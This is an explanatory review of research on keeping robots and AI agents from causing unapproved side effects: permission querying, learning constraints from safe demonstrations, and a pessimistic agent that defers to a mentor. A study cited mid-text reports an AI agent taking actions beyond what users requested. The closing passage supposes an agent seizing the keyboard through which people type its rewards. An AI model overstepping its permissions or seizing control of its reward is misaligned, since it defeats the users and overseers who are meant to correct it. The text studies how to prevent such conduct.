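Suppose the door has a 50 per cent chance of being free, and the rug and the mat 60 per cent each. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the rug and the mat score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the door first. Half the time the door is locked and the robot can stop. Otherwise it asks about the rug and, if that is locked, the mat, for an average of 1.7 questions. A robot that pursued the most likely route would start with the rug or the mat, because each is more likely to be free than the door, and would need 2.24 questions on average.

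This rule can put the questions in a poor order because it ignores how likely it is that a safe route exists. If the door is free with probability 0.9 but the rug and the mat each with probability only 0.1, the rule still puts the door first, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. The other rule estimates how many questions remain if a safe route exists and how many if none does, and takes the probability of each into account. It puts the rug first and then the mat, because both are probably locked, and the robot needs 2.09 questions on average. This rule takes more computation because the robot has to work out the probability that a safe route exists.

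Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on 6 by 6 grids with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. They compared the rules with the exact optimum, with the most-likely-route method, with versions that pursued only one of the two outcomes, and with methods that asked the question that could most change the probability that a safe route exists. Both rules came close to the optimum, and the more elaborate one came closer but needed slightly more computation. With 14 carpets, finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time. A carpet can be free, locked or still unknown, so 14 relevant carpets give 3¹⁴, or nearly 4.8 million, possible states of the robot's knowledge.

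The researchers varied whether permission was generally likely or unlikely. Methods that pursued a single outcome did well when that outcome was likely, while the paper's own rules did well throughout. On a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, the researchers limited the search for routes and blocking sets to five seconds and used whatever it had found. Even with this limit, the more elaborate rule came closest to a hypothetical robot that already knew the answers and asked only the questions needed to prove its conclusion.

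The paper's formula for blocking sets can miss some of them, because it keeps only sets that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose one route changes features A and B, another changes B and C, and a third changes A and C. Locking A and B would block all three routes, but the formula omits this set because it shares two features with the first route. The formula omits every other blocking set too, so a robot that relied on it would wrongly conclude, before asking anything, that it had a safe route. The robot would still do no damage, because the linear program would then return no plan. Using the linear program to check for a safe route, as the researchers did on the larger grid, avoids the error.

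Errors in the assumed probabilities don't make the robot unsafe either. If the prior overestimates the chance that the user allows changes to carpets, the robot asks its questions in a poor order but still waits for permission. In Lavaland, a prior that underestimated the danger of lava could send the robot through it.

### Doors that the robot closes again

A user may not mind the robot opening a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. The 2018 paper calls such features *revertible*. The robot may change them during the task but must restore their starting values by the end.

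The robot now has more questions to choose from, because asking whether d2 is free differs from asking whether it is revertible. If it can ask two questions, the robot using the greedy method asks whether d2 is locked and whether it is revertible, since it might be able to walk through without having to close the door. With MMRQ-k, it asks whether d2 is locked and whether the carpet is locked. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so knowing about the carpet is more useful.

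An engineer can also have the robot treat every door it may open as revertible and close it afterward, even if the user would have let it leave some open. This wastes a few steps, but the robot doesn't have to ask the user which doors can stay open.

But a revertible feature constrains only the final state. One concern in the paper is that an open door lets the cat escape, and the cat could do so before the robot closes the door. A robot might also break what is inside a box and then put the box back in the right place. The box's position would have reverted, and locking would prevent the damage only if the condition of the contents was also a feature.

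### What the lock takes for granted

The lock covers only the changes that the robot's model predicts. If the model doesn't include that wet wheels mark a carpet, the linear program will send the robot across. The constraint at zero also forbids even a tiny probability of an unapproved change, so a robot that slips sideways once in a thousand steps could never pass beside a carpet. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the zero with a small upper limit in such cases, but someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

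Their 2020 paper also assumes that only the robot changes anything. This matters because the lock forbids any state where a feature has changed, whoever changed it. If the model included a child who might run across the carpet, the robot would either find no permitted plan or have to keep the child away. The method would then have a stricter form of the clinginess that troubled Turner.

Locking works only as well as the robot's list of features is complete. Someone writes that list in advance, and the lock, like any default-deny, cannot protect what they leave out. It would protect dominoes in the hall only if the robot's software added a new feature, marked as unknown, for each unfamiliar object.

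This method needs reliable answers from the user. If the user wrongly frees a feature, it loses its protection and the robot has no reason to ask about it again, whereas wrongly locking one only makes the robot take a longer route. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested.

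In one group, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 unrequested actions in this group, and participants had approved 133 of them when it asked. Some may have been happy with the extra actions, and nobody had real money or files at stake. Still, treating every "yes" as proof that an effect is harmless would be unwise.

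The robot treats each box's permission as independent, so an answer about one box tells it nothing about the others. If all three boxes have the same status, it could find out with one question instead of three, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using such correlations when they are guaranteed. Guessing them would be risky, because one box may hold towels and the next glasses.

Permissions can also depend on each other. An owner may accept open interior doors as long as the front door stays shut, or accept the robot moving any one box but not stacking all three in front of the fire exit. If the owner frees each feature separately, the robot may change them all at once. Zhang and colleagues allow for such conditions in principle, but in the worst case the robot must then plan for every combination of feature values.

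Permission can also depend on circumstances, so permission to cross the carpet on a dry day may not extend to a wet one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that their permission decisions for AI agents depended on the scope, risk, task and environment, and that they cared whether an action could be undone. The 2018 and 2020 methods, however, never move a feature out of the free group once the user has cleared it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke a permission.

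### Asking about side effects without a lock

More recent work on choosing questions about side effects doesn't necessarily lock every feature until the user clears it. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), by a team at Oregon State University, describes a robot that learns a penalty for side effects by asking about particular situations. The robot chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request, since a quick approval takes a person less effort than a demonstration but conveys less information.

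The robot groups similar states and initially samples them evenly. After each round of answers, it measures how far the answers differed from its predictions and asks more in the groups where it was most wrong. It chooses a format by weighing the information it expects to gain against the effort involved and the chance that the person will respond. It then trains a classifier to predict whether an action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and applies a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 respectively when planning.

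Before any feedback arrives, the classifier labels every action safe. This is default-allow, so a badly chosen question can lead to damage. In a study with 30 participants, a robot arm learned to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects in between. The researchers compared four ways of choosing questions by the average penalty that the arm incurred afterwards:

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty |
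|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 |
| Reward inference, an earlier method | 5.00 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 |

Choosing the states at random roughly tripled the penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' grids, a random question could make the route longer but could not lead the robot onto a forbidden carpet. The advantage over reward inference is less certain, because the standard error on the 3.83 was 1.21.

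Giving up the lock lets the robot generalise. If it learns that hitting a glass bowl is severe, it can avoid another fragile object without asking, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot has to ask about each one or leave it alone. It can also work where some damage is unavoidable, as in two of the three simulated tests. In one of these, every route broke a vase, and breaking one on a carpet counted as less severe than breaking one on a hard floor. A robot with a strict lock on every vase would have reported no safe route.

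## Two ways to read the same safe demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues' robot learns by asking what it may change. A robot can also learn by watching people do similar jobs safely, but then it has to decide whether they deliberately avoided the things they never did or had no occasion to do them.

Convex constraint learning is default-deny because it permits only behaviour that the demonstrations prove safe. Two earlier methods are default-allow because they forbid a behaviour only if the demonstrator gave up an advantage to avoid it.

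### Permitting only mixtures of the demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, consider demonstrators who want different things but respect the same limits, such as drivers who are heading for different streets and all keep their distance from other cars. The robot knows neither the limits nor what any driver wanted. It does know which features could matter, and it measures the average total of each feature under each demonstrator's policy. If f(π) is the list of totals for a policy π, every limit has the form

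φ · f(π) ≤ ξ

where the weights φ and the threshold ξ are unknown.

Suppose Ann spends 6 seconds on a rug and bumps no doors while carrying laundry, and Ben avoids the rug but bumps two doors. Both respect the limits. A policy with 3 seconds on the rug and one bump lies halfway between them. Any linear limit caps a weighted sum of rug time and bumps, and this policy's sum is the average of Ann's and Ben's. Since both of theirs are within the cap, the average is too. The same is true of any other mixture of safe demonstrations.

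The method has four steps:

1. Compute or estimate the feature totals for each demonstration, and treat each list of totals as a point in space.
2. Find the *convex hull* of the points, which is the set of all their mixtures.
3. Turn each face of the hull into a linear constraint.
4. Find the policy that earns the most reward on the new task while satisfying these constraints.

A trip with 6 seconds on the rug and two bumps isn't a mixture of Ann's and Ben's trips, so the robot isn't allowed to make it. The robot also isn't allowed to make a trip with no rug and no bumps, because every mixture includes time on the rug, bumps, or both. Nothing in the method marks bumps as bad, so an engineer would have to add that.

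Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe. The true limits might be exactly the ones the robot inferred, since every demonstration stays within those limits. In that case, any policy outside the hull would break at least one limit. A limit that forbids a trip with no rug and no bumps would be odd, but it is consistent with what Ann and Ben did.

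The guarantee requires the true limits to be linear in the features. Suppose the features are seconds spent driving fast and seconds spent carrying glasses. One demonstrator drives fast for 10 seconds while carrying nothing, and another carries glasses slowly for 10 seconds. A robot that drives fast for 5 seconds while carrying glasses has totals of 5 and 5, halfway between the two demonstrations, so the method permits it. The danger comes from doing both at once, which neither feature measures. Adding a feature for seconds spent driving fast with glasses solves this, because both demonstrations, and therefore all mixtures of them, have a total of zero for it.

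If the states and actions are finite, the robot can use a separate feature for each state-action pair. Every cost is then linear in these features, but the robot may take an action in a state only if somebody demonstrated it there.

Safe demonstrations are enough to keep the robot safe, but they must also be varied for it to reach the best safe performance. Lindner and colleagues prove that the expected loss of reward falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate, if rewards are linear in the features, each demonstrator behaves optimally, and the robot's tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks. They prove a similar result for demonstrators who don't always behave optimally but are more likely to choose better policies. The true safe set has a finite number of corners, and for any linear reward some corner is optimal, so the robot needs demonstrations at the corners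 that are optimal for its tasks. It would need a demonstration at every corner to recover the whole safe set.

That can take many demonstrations. The paper's bound is 459 if there are at most 10 corners and the owner accepts a 10 per cent chance of any loss. With 100 corners it is about 6,900, and the number of corners can grow steeply with the number of features.

### Tests in grids and at a crossroads

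Lindner and colleagues first tested the method in 10 by 10 grids with 20 goal squares and 10 squares that had limits on how often the agent could visit them. They compared it with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which turned the limits into reward penalties. They also compared it with an idealised imitator that had perfect copies of the demonstrated policies and used whichever scored best on the new task.

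The agents faced the original grid, new goals in the same grid, and a change in how they moved. In the last case, the demonstrators' moves had gone astray at random 20 per cent of the time, while the agent's moves never did. Over 100 random runs per setting, convex constraint learning consistently gave safe policies and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. None of the three penalty methods learned safe policies. The imitator matched convex constraint learning in the first two settings but broke the limits when the movement changed, because the same actions now led to different squares. The hull remains valid after such a change because it restricts the totals a policy produces rather than its actions.

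A penalty can fail even without transfer. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has two actions and may take each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to toss a fair coin. A reward that makes coin-tossing optimal must assign both actions equal value. Always taking the same action is then also optimal, even though it breaks the limit on that action.

The second test used a driving simulator with a four-way junction. A policy counted as safe if the car broke the speed limit or got too close to others in at most 20 per cent of steps, left the road in at most 10 per cent and collided in at most 5 per cent. With about 200 demonstrations, convex constraint learning earned high rewards and stayed within these limits. When the search found no permitted policy, the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward. The penalty methods mostly avoided crashes but broke the speed and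 distance limits when these conflicted with the reward.

The cars also had to drive straight after demonstrations of only left and right turns, and to drive among aggressive drivers after demonstrations among defensive ones. Convex constraint learning remained safe in both cases.

The method could handle driving straight on, a novel effect, because of the features the researchers chose. Their full list had nine, including one for reaching the goal by going straight. For simplicity, they inferred the limits from only the four hazards, so they had decided in advance to put no limits on the goal features. With all nine, the hull would have forbidden driving straight on, because every left or right turn would have had a zero for "straight". Lindner and colleagues say that the method also works with the full list, given more numerous and more diverse demonstrations, but some of those would have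 to go straight.

### Forbidding the shortcuts that people declined

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), Chou, Berenson and Ozay assume that the robot knows what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance. If a cheaper path was available and the demonstrator didn't take it, something on that path must be forbidden. The robot works this out as follows:

1. For each demonstration, sample cheaper paths that have the same start and goal and obey every known rule, such as the limits on steering.
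2. Divide the space into cells, each either safe or unsafe.
3. Mark every cell on a demonstrated path as safe, and require at least one unsafe cell on every cheaper path.
4. Solve an integer program to find a set of unsafe cells that meets these requirements.
5. To find out which cells are certainly unsafe, mark one cell at a time as safe and solve again. If no solution remains, the cell must be unsafe.

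A long shortcut reveals little, because any of its cells might be the unsafe one. The robot therefore also samples paths that differ from a demonstration in only a few places. If only one cell differs, that cell must be unsafe.

In the main illustration, people cross a 5 by 5 grid by the shortest route that avoids a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, any of the 25 cells could be unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible forbidden areas. The table shows how many remain possible after each demonstration.

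| Demonstrations | Using only the safe paths | Also using cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three possibilities differ only in which of two cells are unsafe. At least one of the cells is unsafe, but every shortcut in the grid that passes through one also passes through the other, so more demonstrations of this kind could not show whether the first, the second or both are unsafe.

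The method can also work with features instead of places. From a single safe path over hilly ground, the robot worked out the exact slope above which it would slip.

A cell that lies on no demonstration, and on no path that scores better than a demonstration, can be either safe or unsafe in step 4, so it never counts as certainly unsafe. If an engineer adds a preference between solutions, such as for those in which neighbouring cells are alike, that preference becomes the default.

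Chou and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues both call their estimates conservative, but in opposite senses. Lindner's method, convex constraint learning, never permits anything unsafe, whereas Chou's never forbids anything safe, provided the grid meets certain conditions. Chou's method can also identify only the edge of a forbidden area with certainty. If the robot moves at most half a metre per step, that edge is only the outermost half-metre, because the method can mark a cell as unsafe only when the steps before and after it are known to be safe.

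People don't always take the best permitted path. If a demonstration may take up to 10 per cent longer than necessary, a 10-second trip is evidence only that routes taking less than about 9.1 seconds are not permitted.

### Adding constraints until the behaviour makes sense

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also give the robot the demonstrator's reward, but they assume that people choose better paths more often rather than always:

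P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z(C)

C is the set of forbidden things, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over every path that C allows. Forbidding something removes paths from the sum, which makes the remaining paths more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations therefore removes the paths with the most total probability without ruling out anything demonstrated.

Applied without restriction, this principle leads to default-deny. The demonstrations are most probable if every action that nobody took is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping early:

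1. Start with no constraints.
2. For each state, action and feature that no demonstration touched, calculate how likely a person who obeyed only the constraints found so far would have been to touch it.
3. Provisionally forbid the likeliest.
4. Check how much closer the predicted behaviour has come to the demonstrated behaviour. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, keep the constraint and go back to step 2. Otherwise drop it and stop.

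The test used 100 simulated demonstrations of agents travelling from the bottom left corner of a 9 by 9 grid to the bottom right. The algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely have made that move even without the ban. Lowering the threshold produced more false constraints, and more demonstrations reduced their number.

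In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three clear places as forbidden.

Later research has mostly kept this preference for few constraints. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers usually assume the rewards are observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an objective that subtracts a penalty for the size of the set. A constraint on something absent from training doesn't help explain the demonstrations, so even a tiny penalty excludes it.

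### The dominoes again

Suppose the robot has a feature F that counts the domino rows toppled per trip. The homes where people demonstrated had no dominoes, so every demonstration has F = 0. Any mixture of zeros is zero, so under convex constraint learning the robot isn't allowed to topple a row, even on one trip in a thousand. More demonstrations in the same homes wouldn't change this.

Under Chou's method, the robot looks for faster paths that people chose not to take. None of the paths in those homes had dominoes on them, so the robot has no reason to mark F as unsafe. Under Scobee and Sastry's method, forbidding F rules out no paths and improves nothing, so the algorithm never adds that constraint. When the robot meets dominoes in a new hall, it goes through them to save 4 seconds.

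Now the training hall has a row of dominoes on a direct route that takes 6 seconds, and the owner takes a 10-second detour that differs in no other way. The demonstration still has F = 0, so the hull still forbids toppling. Chou's robot finds that the direct route is faster and that the dominoes are the only thing that could be wrong with it, so it forbids toppling them. If each second subtracts one point, Scobee and Sastry's formula gives an unconstrained person only a 1.8 per cent chance of taking the detour. Forbidding F raises that to 100 per cent, so the algorithm adds the constraint.

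Where the dominoes stand also matters. If they are on a 14-second route and the owner takes a clear 6-second one, someone free to knock them over would almost certainly have taken the same route.

| Training homes | What people did | Mixtures only | Declined shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dominoes | Anything | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Dominoes on a slower route | Took the faster route | Forbidden | Permitted |
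| Dominoes on the fastest route | Went around | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Dominoes on the fastest route | Some went through, some around | Permitted, up to one row per trip | Permitted |

Convex constraint learning gives the same answer in the first three rows, so it cannot distinguish something people avoided from something they never encountered. Lindner and colleagues describe an extension that identifies some policies as definitely unsafe, if the demonstrators were optimal. Suppose one driver speeds in 5 per cent of steps and another in 10 per cent, and the second driver prefers her own policy to the first driver's. With a linear reward, she would like speeding in 15 per cent of steps even more and would have chosen it if it were allowed, so it must break a limit.

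This reasoning extends the line from one demonstration through another. When both have F = 0, every point on the line also has F = 0. A policy that topples dominoes is therefore neither provably safe nor provably unsafe, and whether the robot allows it depends only on the robot's default. Lindner and colleagues suggest that such undetermined policies could be a starting point for active learning, in which the robot would seek out the missing information.

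### How much an omission proves

Suppose a person who doesn't mind an effect would cause it on a fraction *q* of trips. The chance that they never cause it in *N* independent trips is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With the dominoes on the fastest route, *q* is 0.98, so a single detour is strong evidence that the person minds. If *q* is 0.05, the chance takes about 60 trips to fall to 5 per cent. If *q* is 0.001, the chance after 60 trips is still 94 per cent. If the effect was impossible, no number of trips is evidence about whether the person minds.

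Default-allow therefore suits demonstrators who had a real opportunity to cause the effect and something to gain by it. The robot also needs their goal to calculate *q*. If the owner took the detour to check on the cat, both methods that look for declined shortcuts would wrongly forbid dominoes. Convex constraint learning doesn't use the owner's motives, which is an advantage when nobody knows them.

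Default-deny forbids little harmless behaviour when the demonstrations are varied enough to cover most of it. In Chou's 5 by 5 grid, the counts imply that the four demonstrations covered 17 cells and that at least seven of the other eight were unsafe. A robot that forbade every unvisited cell would have wrongly forbidden at most one. After only the first demonstration, though, it would have forbidden 18 cells, at least 10 of them harmless.

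All three methods rely on the demonstrations being safe. If one careless visitor walks through the dominoes, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can no longer forbid toppling them, and the hull expands to include that walk.

### Moving to a different environment

A constraint learned in one setting may not fit another, even if the same things are dangerous in both. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that methods which infer unsafe states from demonstrations tend to recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those in which it has already happened. An expert driver who avoids hitting trees also avoids every combination of position and speed from which a crash can't be prevented. A rule against hitting trees and a rule against entering those states lead to identical driving, so we can't tell from demonstrations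 which one the driver is following.

But whether a collision is inevitable depends on the robot. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. A rule learned from its demonstrations would forbid heading for a vase at that speed from less than half a metre away. A heavier robot that brakes half as hard needs a metre, so at 0.7 metres the rule would permit a state in which it is certain to hit the vase. For a robot that brakes twice as hard, the rule would forbid some safe states. Qadri and colleagues conclude that such constraints can't simply be carried over to different dynamics.

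*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules about the order of events, such as keeping a peg in contact with a surface until it slides into a hole. The algorithm favours short rules that exclude as many of the learner's own past attempts as possible without excluding any expert demonstration. In four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, it had the lowest violation scores of the methods compared, with rewards close to the experts'. A rule learned this way also worked on a real robot when the hole was tilted at a new angle. The default is still to allow, because if the learner had never encountered dominoes, a rule about them would exclude none of its attempts and the algorithm would have no reason to favour it.

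These transfer tests change the layout, the goal or the way things move, but keep the robot's features the same. They are good evidence that a learned limit on speeding still works in heavier traffic, but they don't test how a robot treats a feature that was always zero in training.

An engineer may be able to choose where people give their demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do this to learn rewards instead of constraints. Their algorithm first cycles through environments with different dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the expert's reward, then picks the environments that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers. In the dominoes example, the engineer could similarly set up a row on the shortest route through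 the hall and watch what the owner does.

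## A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

All the methods so far need someone to decide in advance what the agent tracks, such as terrain types, object categories or features it can lock. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no such list. It considers complete hypotheses about how the world works, including some in which an unfamiliar change is disastrous. It can also defer decisions to a *mentor*, which is a human or a known-safe policy.

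A simpler cautious agent would take an action only if it had already seen the mentor take that action in the same state. Cohen and Hutter think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. But in a complex one, the same state hardly ever occurs twice. And if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe last month may not be safe now.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

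A *world-model* is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward, based on its latest action and everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a prior over a set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy in a world-model is

*V* = (1 − γ) × the expected total of (*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …)

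Here γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ keeps *V* between 0 and 1.

At every step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the maximin policy, the one whose lowest value among those world-models is highest.

Suppose the laundry robot has three world-models for the dominoes in the hall:

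| World-model | Probability | Value of going through | Value of going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes don't matter | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Toppling them is a slight nuisance | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Toppling them ends all reward | 0.04 | 0 | 0.76 |

With β = 0.95, the robot keeps the first two world-models, which total 0.96. The worst value is 0.78 for going through and 0.76 for going around, so it goes through. With β = 0.97, it has to keep all three, so the worst value of going through falls to 0 and the robot goes around.

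In the earlier maximin examples, an engineer had to set a ceiling on the penalty. Here the limits on reward provide that ceiling, because the worst possible outcome is zero reward forever. The engineer instead sets β, which determines how unlikely a disaster must be before the robot may ignore it. The robot keeps every world-model whose probability is above 1 − β.

### When the mentor decides

An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so it might never learn that a harmless effect is harmless. The mentor makes up for this. The agent keeps a second set of hypotheses, called mentor-models, about how the mentor chooses actions, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it goes through these steps:

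1. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior probabilities.
2. Calculate *X*, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. Calculate *Y*, the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy.
4. Draw a positive random number *Z*, for instance one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
5. Defer if *X* is greater than *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is zero.

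With β = 0.97, the robot's own plan has a worst-case value of *Y* = 0.76. Suppose it draws the first world-model and a mentor who walks straight through the dominoes, so that *X* = 0.80. It then defers if *Z* is below 0.04, which happens 2 per cent of the time. If *X* were 1 and *Y* were 0.2, it would defer 40 per cent of the time. The agent defers more often when the mentor might gain more over the agent's cautious plan.

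*Y* is zero when every policy leads to zero reward in at least one of the world-models the agent has kept. Suppose the dominoes block the only route, and the robot has also kept a world-model in which failing to deliver the laundry ends all reward. Going through them and staying put then both have a worst-case value of zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer either and always defers. To prevent it from deferring forever, Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards people actually give never fall below some small positive number, so experience keeps refuting world-models that predict zero.

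If the mentor walks through the dominoes and the rewards continue, the robot rules out the third world-model. The other two now have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06, and the robot goes through the dominoes itself next time.

### Three results

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's real policy is among its mentor-models. They then prove the following:

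- **The agent comes to do at least as well as the mentor.** With probability 1, the limit inferior of (value of the agent's pessimistic policy − value of the mentor's policy) is at least 0 as time goes on.
- **The agent asks less and less.** With probability 1, the chance that it defers at a given step tends to 0.
- **The agent probably never causes a new kind of event by itself.** For any event *E* that is simple enough to compute, the following holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*). At every step, if *E* has never happened before, it does not happen now unless the mentor chose the action.

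In the last result, *w* is the prior probability of the true world-model and *c* is a positive constant that depends on *E*. *E* is "simple enough" if a program with limited time and memory can check whether it has just happened. The engineer sets these limits by choosing the set of world-models. For example, if the set contains every world-model that a program can run in polynomial time, the result covers every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

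The first two results hold only in the limit and don't say how long the agent takes to get there. The first also compares the two values from whatever situation the agent has reached, so an agent that had burned the house down could still match what the mentor would achieve in the ruins. Only the third result addresses whether the agent burns the house down in the first place.

### Why the agent avoids first-time events

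The proof invents a second world for each event. Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E be a copy that behaves identically until *E* happens and then gives zero reward for ever. The constant *c* is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of μ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. As long as *E* has never happened, μ and μ_E make the same predictions. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratio between their probabilities at *c*, however much the agent observes.
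2. The true world-model is unlikely to lose much of its probability. The chance that its posterior ever falls to one *k*th of its prior is at most 1/*k*.
3. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is therefore likely to stay among the world-models the agent keeps.
4. Any policy that would cause *E* now has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks a policy with a positive worst case if there is one and otherwise defers.

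The pessimistic agent avoids toppling the dominoes because no amount of ordinary experience can rule out that doing so would be a disaster. In the first laundry example, the same ambiguity left them unprotected.

The engineer needs only an upper limit on how hard the event is to compute, and nobody has to describe the event or even think of it. But β may have to be extremely high. Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001. With β = 0.97, the formula gives a probability of at least −2,999, which guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. That one guarantee then covers all events with a *c* of at least 0.001 together, because the proof depends only on how far the true world-model's probability falls.

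Cohen and Hutter suggest raising *w* by letting the mentor choose the first *N* actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. In the example, even *w* = 1 would require β = 0.99999.

The value of β also determines which events the agent treats as new. Every moment is new in some respect, so an agent that avoided everything unprecedented could never act. The natural prior halves a world-model's probability for every extra bit in the program that describes it. Suppose "a row of dominoes falls" adds 20 bits to the program and "a row of 41 dominoes falls on a Tuesday while the radio is on" adds 60. The constant *c* is then about one in a million for the first event and one in a billion billion for the second. With a suitable β, the agent avoids toppling its first row of dominoes, but it doesn't avoid toppling a later row just because it has never toppled 41 dominoes on a Tuesday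 with the radio on.

But program length depends on the programming language. A language with a short word for "domino" allows shorter programs for events involving dominoes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use the same kind of prior in a later paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), and admit that there are no clear criteria for choosing the language. The engineer no longer writes a list of features, but the choice of language still influences which novel effects the agent avoids.

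### What the guarantee takes for granted

If the true world is not among the world-models, *w* is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter answer that the set can include every world-model that a computer could in principle simulate, so it is harmless to assume that the set contains the true world. But no real computer could run the agent except with a very simple set of world-models. They hope practical approximations will preserve the results, and argue that any progress in approximating Bayesian reasoning will help this agent too.

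In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen is less hopeful about approximations and says that people may never find one that preserves the safety results (michaelcohen, 2020). He imagines replacing the minimum over world-models with an adversary, which would search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. The adversary might miss the world-model that mattered.

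The post also points out that the theorem covers only actions that cause an event immediately, whereas Krakovna's vase on the conveyor belt breaks later. The theorem still applies in principle, because "the robot takes an action that will probably break a vase eventually" is itself an event, and it happens as soon as the robot lets go of the vase. But recognising this event requires predicting the future, so it may be too hard for the chosen set of world-models to compute, and a more complex event also needs a higher β.

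The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions. If the mentor flattens a child's row of dominoes, the guarantee still holds, and the robot may learn that doing so is acceptable. The robot might not lose its caution at once, because "a second row falls" is also an event that has never happened, with its own copy of the world in which that event ends all reward. But the first demonstration rules out every world-model in which toppling one row ends all reward.

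Cohen and Hutter reply that the result is useful when people trust the mentor not to cause a given catastrophe. The mentor doesn't have to recognise danger or intervene in time. A person might not notice that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to stumble into that sequence. In their design, the agent's pessimism keeps it safe, and the mentor ensures that it performs reasonably well.

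### How useful a pessimist can be

The construction of μ_E works for any event, good or bad. If *E* is "the robot picks up a pot of gold", there is a world in which doing so ends all reward, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves the gold where it is until the mentor has picked some up.

The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, so the mentor averages ¾. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is. It has seen both actions, so it can earn more without doing anything new.

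In their informal appendix, they argue that such improvements could be large. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent should exploit a pattern that its observations make at least 99 per cent likely to be real. They suggest, hesitantly, that people overlook patterns that strong "very often". An agent that only imitated its mentor would overlook them too.

However, the argument for usefulness assumes β = 0.99, whereas a meaningful guarantee may need a β much closer to 1. In the numerical example above, the useful agent and the safe agent have different values of β. Cohen acknowledges in the michaelcohen post that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could be confident was safe. A more pessimistic agent would also need more observations before it started acting.

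Rohin Shah, replying to the post, compares the design to inverse reward design and to penalties on an agent's impact. He doubts that a method with no information about human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques. But he thinks people underrate the idea that avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

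The appendix describes another benefit of pessimism. Suppose people in Oxford type in the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent's observations fit two world-models, one in which the reward depends on how satisfied those people are and one in which it depends on which keys are pressed. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both world-models gives this plan a low value, because seizing the keyboard would probably leave those people dissatisfied. Cohen suspects that this benefit requires less pessimism (a much lower β) than a strong guarantee against an unprecedented catastrophe does. He and Hutter present it as a motivation for pessimism and say they have not settled the matter.

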